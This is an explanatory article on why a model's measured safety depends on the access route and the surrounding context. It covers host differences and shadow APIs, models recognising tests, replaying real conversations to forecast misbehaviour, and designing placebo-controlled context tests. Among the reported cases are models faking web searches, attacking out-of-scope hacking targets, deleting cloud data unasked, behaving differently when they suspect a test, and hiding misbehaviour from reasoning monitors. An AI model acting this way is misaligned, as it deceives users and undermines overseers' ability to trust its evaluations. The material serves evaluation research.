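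Only OpenAI could confirm this. The researchers suspected that the problem was limited to fine-tuned models but said they had not checked. One reader replied that the ordinary GPT-4o-mini also answered the same prompt very differently through the two APIs, with a bare rejection from one and detailed reasoning from the other. The reader gave no counts, so it's unclear how far the problem extends to models without fine-tuning.

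The grammar model was also the most extreme case the researchers found. Other models they had trained in ways that led to harmful behaviour misbehaved to about the same degree through both APIs, though their answers to particular prompts differed. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model would be wise to run its safety tests through the same API its product will use.

### One model from several hosts

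Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so any company can host them and sell access. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Hosts of the same model differed in how much text they accepted, which request formats they supported and how they reported errors. Li and colleagues work for a company that routes requests between hosts, so they have a commercial interest in such differences. They did not measure the quality or safety of the answers, but a length limit could affect safety, for example if a host shortens a long conversation by cutting its start, which may contain the developer's safety instructions.

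Hosts can also change the model itself. Many use quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory and money. Because the original weights are public, a tester can run them and compare their answers with a host's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this for four of Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. The figure is from the summer of 2024 and doesn't show whether any of the 11 was less safe.

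Resold access to closed models can be much less reliable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", which sell cheap access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Harmfulness scores were sometimes slightly lower than through the official API and sometimes nearly twice as high. A safety paper that relied on one of these services could therefore have made the named model look safer or more dangerous than it was.

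*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* adds four small probes of deployed systems. One compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, and another sent repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. A third compared languages within a single deployment, where an English-only study such as *Dual Standards* would miss any differences. The fourth looked at replies that steer the user towards safety without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Behaviour varied in all four respects. The probes are meant to illustrate such variation, so they don't show how common or large it is.

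One researcher's test in June 2026 suggests that the gap can be very large for a recent closed model. The researcher sent 100 harmful requests to a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's API and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. According to a panel of eleven AI judges, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. As a check, the researcher later sent the requests through OpenRouter twice and found no such gap between the two sets of answers.

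The OpenRouter results also changed over time. Five measurements of the same dated version over twelve days gave compliance rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. Between the first two runs, 36 of the 100 decisions flipped, although the total stayed the same. But noise of that kind is very unlikely to explain the drop from 57% to 19%.

These numbers come from one person's test of one model and one router. The system prompt instructed the model to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful requests, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Moderators of the forum where the researcher posted the results objected to the post under a rule against text written or edited with language models. They objected to the writing, not the data, and the researcher released the logs of the calls. The test is reasonable evidence that a gap this large can occur, but it doesn't show how often.

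### Detecting a difference without finding its cause

The probability that a route returns a particular answer to a request depends on the route's weights, hidden prompts, filters and settings. If enough samples show that this probability differs between two routes, at least one of those factors must differ too. But many combinations of them produce the same probabilities, so we often can't tell from the answers which factor is responsible.

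Suppose route A helps with 40 of 100 harmful requests and route B helps with 10. Route B might run the same model behind a filter that stops three quarters of the harmful answers. It might send three quarters of the requests to a second model that always refuses. Or it might add a hidden instruction that makes the first model more cautious. Each of these would produce about 10 harmful answers, so sending 10,000 requests would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations.

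Outsiders can sometimes rule out a possible cause of the difference between two routes by imitating one layer. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to their API requests. The API answers then varied from run to run about as much as those on the websites, but the average absolute gap in scores barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings also made no significant difference to accuracy. These results suggest that neither the system prompt nor the sampling settings were the main cause of the gap, but they are not conclusive because the circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also couldn't confirm that both routes used the same weights, which they call a central limitation.

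The form of a refusal can also suggest where it came from. When an API returns no text, or marks the response as stopped for safety, this suggests that something other than the model's own wording ended the exchange. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found this in 9.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to a set of 200 prompts, and never for the open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests requests about biological research, found that nearly all of the strict refusals from Anthropic's API carried the same safety code, and therefore attributes them to the access path rather than the weights. A refusal in ordinary sentences is harder to trace, because training, a hidden prompt or a fallback model could each have produced it.

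The model's own explanation for a refusal may not reveal the cause. In the June test, Gemini often justified its refusals on Google's API by citing a numbered "strict refusal" rule, though the researcher's prompt contained no such rule. Google may have added a hidden one, or the model may have made it up. Switching off Google's documented content filters barely changed how often the model complied, so those filters probably weren't the cause. Hidden prompts, different weights and undocumented filters remained possible causes. The researcher also couldn't see whether OpenRouter had changed the requests before passing them on.

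It can be hard to tell from text alone even whether a host is running the advertised weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised version, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the models about their size or compression worked less than 5% of the time. The probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text are much more revealing, but many APIs don't provide them.

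A host can make detection harder still by recognising well-known benchmark questions, sending those to the genuine model and using a cheaper one for everything else, as Cai and colleagues describe. Two routes could then match perfectly on a public safety test even though one of them answers its customers with the cheaper model.

Fingerprinting methods work better when the tester has a trusted copy of the model to compare against. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a reference fingerprint for each claimed model and checks whether an endpoint's answers fit it. If they don't, the method can estimate which other known model is answering. Zhang, Jiang and their co-workers used a different fingerprinting method to check 24 shadow endpoints, and 11 failed. They treat a match with another model as support for substitution rather than proof. Fingerprints are less useful for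 comparing a company's website with its API, because the tester has no independent copy of a closed model's weights to use as the reference.

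## Replaying real conversations, and models that recognise tests

A model, like a dishonest host, could recognise benchmark questions and handle them differently. Test recognition, which most papers call evaluation awareness, is a model's inference that someone is evaluating it. Test recognition means that missing product context can distort a safety score in a second way. When the question about the login check arrives alone, the model has less reason to think the programmer owns the website. It also has more reason to think there is no programmer, because a request from a real code editor would normally come with files, tools and long instructions.

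Recognising a test could raise or lower a model's score. The model may be more careful if it suspects someone is grading it, or less careful if it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions both possibilities.

### What gives a test away

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (2025), an interim report from the MATS research programme, was an early attempt to find the cues models use to recognise tests. Three researchers rated 198 chats and agent transcripts for how real they seemed, then asked models about the same material in 162 different wordings. The answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the human ratings at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent transcripts.

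In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typing errors suggested a real user. Agent transcripts looked less real to the models if they contained simplified tools or placeholder paths such as "/testbed/", and more real if the user changed the requirements halfway through. Some of these correlations may be accidents of the sample. For example, a formal system prompt made agent transcripts look real but chats look fake, probably because the researchers had produced their "real" agent transcripts with one coding tool.

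Harmful requests also made a scenario look like a test. A tester can replace the placeholder paths with realistic ones, but can't remove the harmful request from a test of refusals.

Models seem much less likely to judge ordinary coding work a test when they see the full product context. In a comment on the report, a reader described showing Claude Sonnet 4 a random sample of 100 prompts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, complete with system prompts and tool definitions. The model judged 94 of them real on all three tries, and the other six may have been tests. Wording the question differently produced many more false alarms, so these rates depend heavily on the wording.

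### Recognition in tests and in real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured in three ways whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised tests. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or not. Monitors also searched the model's own reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the answer. OpenAI tracks this broader category partly because models' reasoning may not clearly distinguish "the evaluation" from "the training environment".

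| Measure | Real ChatGPT conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy called it a test | 5.38% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Reasoning included metagaming | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

Alignment tests look for behaviour such as deception and sabotage, and capability tests measure skills such as coding. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic often came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

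The top row shows what GPT-5.2 can work out when asked, not what it was considering as it answered. In the capability tests, the separate copy was almost always right, yet the monitors never found the original model reasoning about an alignment test. The 26.80% is also less typical of its group than it looks, because one test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, supplied about 6,000 of the group's 10,000 runs and nearly all of the flagged ones. Eight of the group's 15 tests had no flagged runs.

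Newer models more often mention being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of its runs with GPT-6 Astra and 27.7% with GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shows even more signs of recognising tests.

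Establishing how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is much harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A small change to the instructions had a large effect. But Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the 60 runs are weak evidence of what it would do on real networks. AISI is running further experiments to find out.

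### How deployment simulation works

Artificial context can let a model recognise a test, so Williams and colleagues use real context instead. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real conversations using a model the company has not yet released.

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It draws a random sample of user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, with identifying details removed. For each message, it deletes everything that came after it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 then writes the next answer in an environment built to resemble the product. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and AI graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The share of answers that a grader flags becomes the forecast. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compares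 the two rates.

The method replays only one answer per conversation, so it misses any trouble that would develop as the user responds to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The replayed conversations did not look much like tests. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, close to the 5.38% for real traffic. Remarks about alignment tests appeared in 0.007% and metagaming in 0.076%, both slightly below the rates in real traffic.

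### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tools. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

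They compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. The real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

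Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism. It had found no unsafe answers on that subject from any model, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the newer test would have scored nine out of ten and the older one seven. When smaller changes are included, the newer test scores 20 out of 27 and the older one 16.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that roughly separates the common from the rare will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

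Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this "previous-rate" forecast, and it did not. They scored each forecast by

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the predicted rate and K is the number of the N sampled answers that the grader flagged. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better).

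A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate that average. The simulation correctly forecast a large rise in false statements about tools, from 65 to about 200 per 100,000 answers. But its error on invented facts slightly outweighed that gain in accuracy. It forecast 127 per 100,000, while the real rate was 322, not far above GPT-5.2's 268.

When the real rate changes little, the previous rate is already a good prediction. The simulation came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This suggests the method is most useful for detecting large changes, though a developer can't know before a release which cases those will be.

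The comparison with Challenging Prompts went better, with a lower loss on six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). But the researchers found and corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the results, and they say nobody should treat this test as confirmatory.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common. In a retrospective check, the automated audit found calculator hacking in simulated answers from GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, so the method could detect the behaviour and still badly misjudge how common it would become.

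### Why the environment caused the largest misses

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's time, and r(5.4) for its real rate after release. Then

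r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket compares one model in one simulated environment on older and newer conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The right-hand bracket compares the same model inside the simulation and inside ChatGPT, on conversations from the same period, so any difference beyond chance must come from the environment. The researchers call the size of this difference the environment-fidelity error.

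The two errors can partly cancel, but in the worst forecasts most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect that the software they used to generate answers differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Real conversation text is therefore not enough to reproduce how a product behaves. This makes sense especially for calculator hacking, which requires a browser tool.

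The product also changes while a single model is in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one release to the next. OpenAI was updating system prompts during this time, so these figures don't show how much of the variation came from the prompts and how much from changing conversations.

### Replaying work that uses tools

The main study provides little evidence about code editors because its sample lacked most of the context they inject. It excluded traffic from the API and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments.

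Coding sessions are also harder to replay. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the new model may run commands that the old one never tried. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff and had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

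This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge, GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The sample included only sessions for which the researchers could recover the full state of the code, and a stronger judge might tell the continuations apart more often.

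OpenAI used the method on both kinds of traffic for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. To check the simulation, it replayed GPT-5.5's ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It then compared simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated GPT-5.5 rather than with real traffic. This comparison is still correct if the simulated environment halves both models' rates, but it can mislead if the environment affects one model more. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation, and a developer that keeps improving its method may never test its predictions.

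For internal coding work, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size, which is good evidence for the method. OpenAI also noticed that the problem could be worse under system prompts that stress persistence, so a forecast made with one system prompt may not hold for a product that uses another.

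The replay for GPT-6 Astra in September used 54,218 internal Codex tasks, with the production scaffold and each model's own system prompt. Monitors flagged a seriously unwanted action in 34 of Astra's continuations, 53% fewer than the 73 flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed test recognition in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. Replay had kept recognition close to its normal level in ordinary chats, but not in these Codex tasks.

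OpenAI checked whether test recognition explained Astra's better result by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Recognition expressed in the models' reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the check can't rule out recognition that did not appear in their reasoning. The monitors also judged misbehaviour by reading that reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there, so some of the drop in flags could be due to the monitors missing more of it.

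### Can outsiders replay coding sessions?

Researchers outside a company can't see its private traffic, but some users have made their conversations public. Williams and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the WildChat dataset. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were correct 63.9% of the time. This is a useful result from such old data, but it covers only chat.

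The closest equivalent for coding is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, whose developers chose to record their work with a tool called Entire. The sessions come from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents. The logs include users' prompts, agents' answers, tool calls and their results, and sometimes the agent's reasoning. Each checkpoint also links to a saved version of the project's code.

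An outsider could use these records to build much of what OpenAI gave its tool simulator: the original session, the code from about the right time, and a database of two million tool calls. Other researchers have turned some of the sessions into tasks that an agent can run with a simulated user. However, the private network services that an agent might have contacted are missing, and code that the developer never saved may be missing too.

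The record of injected context is less complete. Baumann and colleagues don't list system prompts or tool definitions among the logs' contents. They had to filter out tagged messages from host applications before sorting users' prompts by topic, so the logs do contain some injected text. A tester could capture the missing context by running the same version of the agent and recording its requests. But a file list or reminder that depended on what was on the developer's screen at that moment would be lost unless the log had kept it.

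The researchers also remove names, email addresses and passwords before they publish a session. This protects the developers, but a model might take any obvious gaps or generic placeholders left behind as signs of a test. The collection excludes sessions in which the developer threw away all of the agent's work. Sessions in which injected context sent the agent to the wrong file may be among those most likely to be missing.

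SWE-chat is therefore good enough to test how a new model handles realistic coding work, but not to reproduce exactly what a model received in someone's editor. Before trusting a forecast from it, an outsider could replay some sessions with the model that originally produced them, if it is still available, and compare its behaviour with the log. A large difference would mean that the reconstruction had lost something that affects behaviour, possibly the injected context.

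## How to design a test of context effects

Replaying real sessions shows how a model behaves in a realistic context, but not which part of the context causes that behaviour. To find out how one part affects behaviour, a tester has to send the same prompts with and without it and keep everything else unchanged.

### Five conditions

A basic test of a code editor needs five versions of each request:

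| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Bare API | The user's prompt alone |
| System prompt only | The prompt and the editor's standing instructions |
| Placebo context | The prompt and neutral text in the same form as the editor's injected context |
| Real injected context | The prompt and the text the editor injects, such as the open file and the list of recent files |
| Full product | Whatever the editor sends when someone types the prompt into it |

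Comparing the system prompt with the bare API gives the effect of the instructions. Comparing the placebo with the bare API gives the effect of adding any text of that kind, and comparing the real context with the placebo gives the effect of the real context's content. The last two effects add up to the difference between the real context and the bare API.

The full product also has tools, filters, routing and its own settings. If it gives more unsafe answers than the bare API, the tester knows that the API score doesn't apply to the product, but not which of these caused the difference.

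### When to cross the conditions

Outside the product, none of the five conditions combines the system prompt with the injected context, and the two may not simply add up. Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe over the bare API, 6% with the system prompt and 17% with the context. If the effects added up, the combination would give 13%. But the system prompt might tell the model to treat open files as the user's own work, which could make a suspicious file more reassuring, and the real figure might be 18%. The interaction is the amount by which one layer changes the effect of the other:

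interaction = (both − system prompt only) − (context only − bare)

With these invented numbers it is (18 − 6) − (17 − 10), or 5 points.

Measuring how the system prompt and the context interact requires a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. Here, this adds two conditions, the system prompt with the placebo and the system prompt with the real context. The second condition is also the best comparison for the full product, because the remaining difference must come from tools, filters, routing or settings.

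A factorial design is necessary when a claim is about a combination of layers, or when one layer refers to another, such as a rule about recently viewed files. Mahmud and colleagues tested notes about a database connection both separately and in combination. Adding the connection's mode to an explicit request for crash safety cut Gemma 4's unsafe share from 51% to 2%, but the local models stayed at 52%, so their results alone could not have predicted the drop in Gemma 4.

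Someone who only wants to know whether the product is as safe as the API can compare those two conditions and skip the factorial design, which needs many more prompts. An interaction combines four measurements instead of two, so detecting one takes roughly twice as many prompts as detecting a simple difference of the same size. The number of conditions also grows quickly, since six layers that can each be on or off make 64 combinations.

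Crossing conditions separates the effects of different factors only if the tester varies those factors independently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested map-reduce and other scaffolds, ran every model in every configuration on every benchmark. But each scaffold came with its own internal prompts, which in some calls replaced the benchmark's instructions. The results therefore show the combined effect of each scaffold and its prompts.

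### Choosing a placebo

A placebo for the project with the login page might be the files of a program that converts recipes. It should have the same tags, length and position in the request, and about as many file paths.

These details matter because neutral text can change a safety score a great deal. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. Without a placebo, a tester might have attributed either change to the content of the long context. GPT-4.1-nano also completed more of the harmful tasks with ordinary prose than with random tokens, and performed worst when the padding described other tasks. Both models' performance declined faster when the padding came after the task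 instead of before it.

These are older models, and a list of recent files is far shorter than 200,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, so a tester should record whether the model can still do harmless tasks with the same padding.

A test needs several placebos, because two neutral texts can have different effects. *The Quine Test* (2026) measured how closely models' answers matched their usual ones. The score fell from 0.979 to 0.954 after a passage about ocean currents and to 0.943 after one about everyday scenes. Averaging the results across placebos makes it less likely that the comparison will depend on a quirk of one text.

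It also helps to read some of the answers. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve* (2026), models had to solve a problem after reading solutions to unrelated ones. Of the 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. A model in an editor could similarly start working on the recipe program. If the scorer counted that as a safe response, the placebo would seem to make the model safer.

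The model can still infer from the recipe files that the user is a programmer with a project open. If that fact alone makes the model more willing to help, the placebo will have the same effect as the real context, and comparing the two won't reveal it. A second placebo made of ordinary prose can show whether this has happened. The recipe files do help control for test recognition, because both requests look as if they came from an editor.

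### Capturing and sending the requests

To reproduce injected context, a tester has to know exactly what the editor sent. VS Code's debug view shows this for its own chat. VS Code warns that the logs can contain source code and other sensitive data, so testers need to check them before publishing them.

Claude Code can export similar records. One setting logs the request and response of every model call, according to the documentation of LangWatch, a monitoring service. Anthropic also describes a detailed tracing mode that exports the complete system prompt and the reminders. By default, this mode truncates any value longer than 60 KB, so a tester should check that the end of a long prompt was exported.

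The tester can then rebuild the API conditions from the captured text, with each piece in its original position. The tester should keep the product's version and settings fixed for the whole test, which may mean turning off automatic updates.

Reasoning is an important setting to hold constant. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained an open model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model answered questions about its own interests roughly as well as a version trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the right kind of answer 30 percentage points less often. If an editor turns reasoning down to save time and the API test leaves it on, that setting could cause a difference that the tester attributes to context.

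Temperature is harder to control, because the setting doesn't work on every model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek's documentation, setting the temperature for its reasoning model has no effect and produces no error. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats with GPT-4o-mini.

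Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can also distort the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the lower temperature is the subject of study. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" and gives the unsafe answer 40% of the time at the product's temperature. At temperature zero it would always give the safe answer, because that is the likelier one, and the test would miss a risk that users still face. It makes more sense to test at the product's temperature, if the tester can find out what it is, and reduce noise by repeating prompts.

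The conditions should also run at about the same time. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and a hosted model may change during a test. If a tester runs the bare API on Monday and the editor on Tuesday, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the editor or from a change in the model or server. It is better to run each prompt under all the conditions within a few minutes, in shuffled order. Every request also needs a new session, and the editor may need resetting so that files from one trial don't appear in the next trial's list.

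Finally, the tester should check which model answered. Gringras discarded 2,000 answers because Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro, had produced them. In the full product condition, the tester should keep a fallback model's answers in the main result and also count them separately.

### Repeating and scoring

A model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time, so each prompt should be run several times in each condition. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference a test could reliably detect was 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Further repeats help less and less because they reduce only the randomness in the answers and don't make the 198 questions more representative.

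Repeats also don't count as extra prompts, so the tester should average the answers to each prompt and analyse the averages. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each task 13 times and found that those runs were worth between about one and five independent observations, depending on the model and the outcome. Counting all 13 as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

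Testers can use the repeats to check their method by splitting the answers from one condition into two halves and comparing them. The true difference between the halves is zero. Kaplan ran this null test on 40 versions of the models, and the 95% interval for one set of questions excluded zero in two of them, as expected by chance. If a tester's null tests exclude zero much more often than that, something is wrong with the method.

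One scorer should grade all the answers without knowing which condition produced them. A fixed bias in the scorer then distorts the comparison less, because it affects both conditions. Differences in style between conditions can still mislead the scorer. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes how automatic safety scorers can pass a harmful answer because its wording resembles a refusal. If an editor's system prompt makes the model open with a caution, the scorer might grade the answer as safer because of the caution and miss harmful content after it.

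Removing file paths, tags and other signs of the editor before scoring helps keep the scorer blind to the condition, and Gringras removed traces of the scaffold for the same reason. Goh and colleagues also recommend checking any automatic scorer against human judgements. It helps if people grade a sample from every condition, because a scorer that agrees with them on bare API answers might still do badly on answers full of code.

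Blind scoring is a problem when the right answer depends on the context, as it does with the question about the login check. One solution is to use requests that are harmful whatever files are open, such as a request for code that steals other people's passwords. A separate set of harmless requests can show whether the context causes unnecessary refusals.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A tester sends the same 200 harmful prompts in three of the conditions, once per condition. The model gives 20 unsafe answers over the bare API, 22 with the placebo and 34 with the editor's context.

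The totals alone leave out useful information, because the same prompts ran in every condition. With the editor's context, 20 prompts produced an unsafe answer that had been safe over the bare API, and 6 changed in the opposite direction. The other 174 came out the same both times. Let d be 1 for each of the 20 prompts, −1 for each of the 6 and 0 for the rest. The average difference is (20 − 6) / 200, or 7 points. Miller's formula for its standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary between samples of prompts, is

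SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Here dᵢ is the difference for prompt i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of prompts. The sum is 26 − 200 × 0.07² = 25.02, and dividing it by 200 × 199 and taking the square root gives 0.025, or 2.5 points. The 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. The same calculation works for the other two pairs:

| Comparison | Unsafe only in the first | Unsafe only in the second | Difference in points | 95% interval |
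|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor and bare API | 20 | 6 | 7 | 2.1 to 11.9 |
| Placebo and bare API | 7 | 5 | 1 | −2.4 to 4.4 |
| Editor and placebo | 17 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 to 10.5 |

The editor's context made unsafe answers more common, and comparing it with the placebo indicates that its content caused at least part of the increase. The size of the effect is much less certain, since anything from about 2 to 12 points fits the data.

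Pairing the prompts narrowed the interval enough to exclude zero. If the tester had treated the editor and placebo results as two unrelated groups of 200, the interval would have run from about −0.8 to 12.8, and the tester could not have ruled out that the content had no effect.

The direct comparison between the editor and the placebo is essential. Even if the editor differs clearly from the bare API and the placebo doesn't, that doesn't show that the editor is worse than the placebo. The two effects may be nearly the same size, with one just large enough to detect and the other just too small. *Form, Not Content* (İşcan, 2026) requires real content to beat both the untreated baseline and a placebo of the same form. Small coding models got another try at 40 hard tasks. They passed the initial tests on 10 when they received information about their errors and on 12 when they received a placebo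 with that information removed. Without a placebo, researchers could have credited the error information with any improvement that came from the form of the prompt.

Five conditions give ten possible pairs, and the difference in one of them may look important by chance. The tester should name the two or three main comparisons in advance and correct for the number of comparisons. Holm's method, available in the software library *evalci* (2026), sets the strictest threshold for the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. Both of the editor's differences in the example meet these thresholds.

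### No difference found is not equivalence

The placebo's interval includes zero, so the tester has not detected an effect of adding neutral text. It also includes an increase of 4 points, so there may still be an effect.

To show that two conditions are practically the same, the tester must first decide how large a difference would matter. Suppose they chose 2 points before the test. The tester then usually calculates a 90% interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one against a large increase and one against a large decrease, each with a 5% risk of error. For the placebo, the interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.9, so the tester can't claim equivalence within 2 points. Kaplan suggests reporting the smallest range around zero that contains the whole interval, which here would be plus or minus 3.9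 points.

Even a tie can be inconclusive. İşcan also trained models on information about errors, and they solved 8 tasks, the same number as the untrained models. İşcan states that this is not evidence of equivalence, and a test with so few tasks could easily miss a sizeable difference.

Conversely, a large test can show that an effect is real but too small to matter. Gringras found that the ReAct scaffold's loss of 0.8 points was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but it counted as no practical difference.

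Showing equivalence takes many more prompts than the example has. Suppose the placebo truly has no effect and the result differs between the two conditions for 6% of prompts, as it did in the example. The tester would need about 1,300 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. If the placebo instead adds 1 point, the tester would need about 3,700.

A tester who can't run that many might use a wider margin, but should choose it before seeing the results. The acceptable margin depends on the harm. A margin of two percentage points allows one more unsafe answer per 50 harmful requests, which might be tolerable for mildly biased remarks but not for working malware.

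### Sampling contexts as well as prompts

All 200 prompts in the example ran with one project open. They can give a good estimate of that project's effect, but a different project might make the model more cautious. Adding more prompts wouldn't reveal this, just as adding tasks can't make up for testing in only one scaffold.

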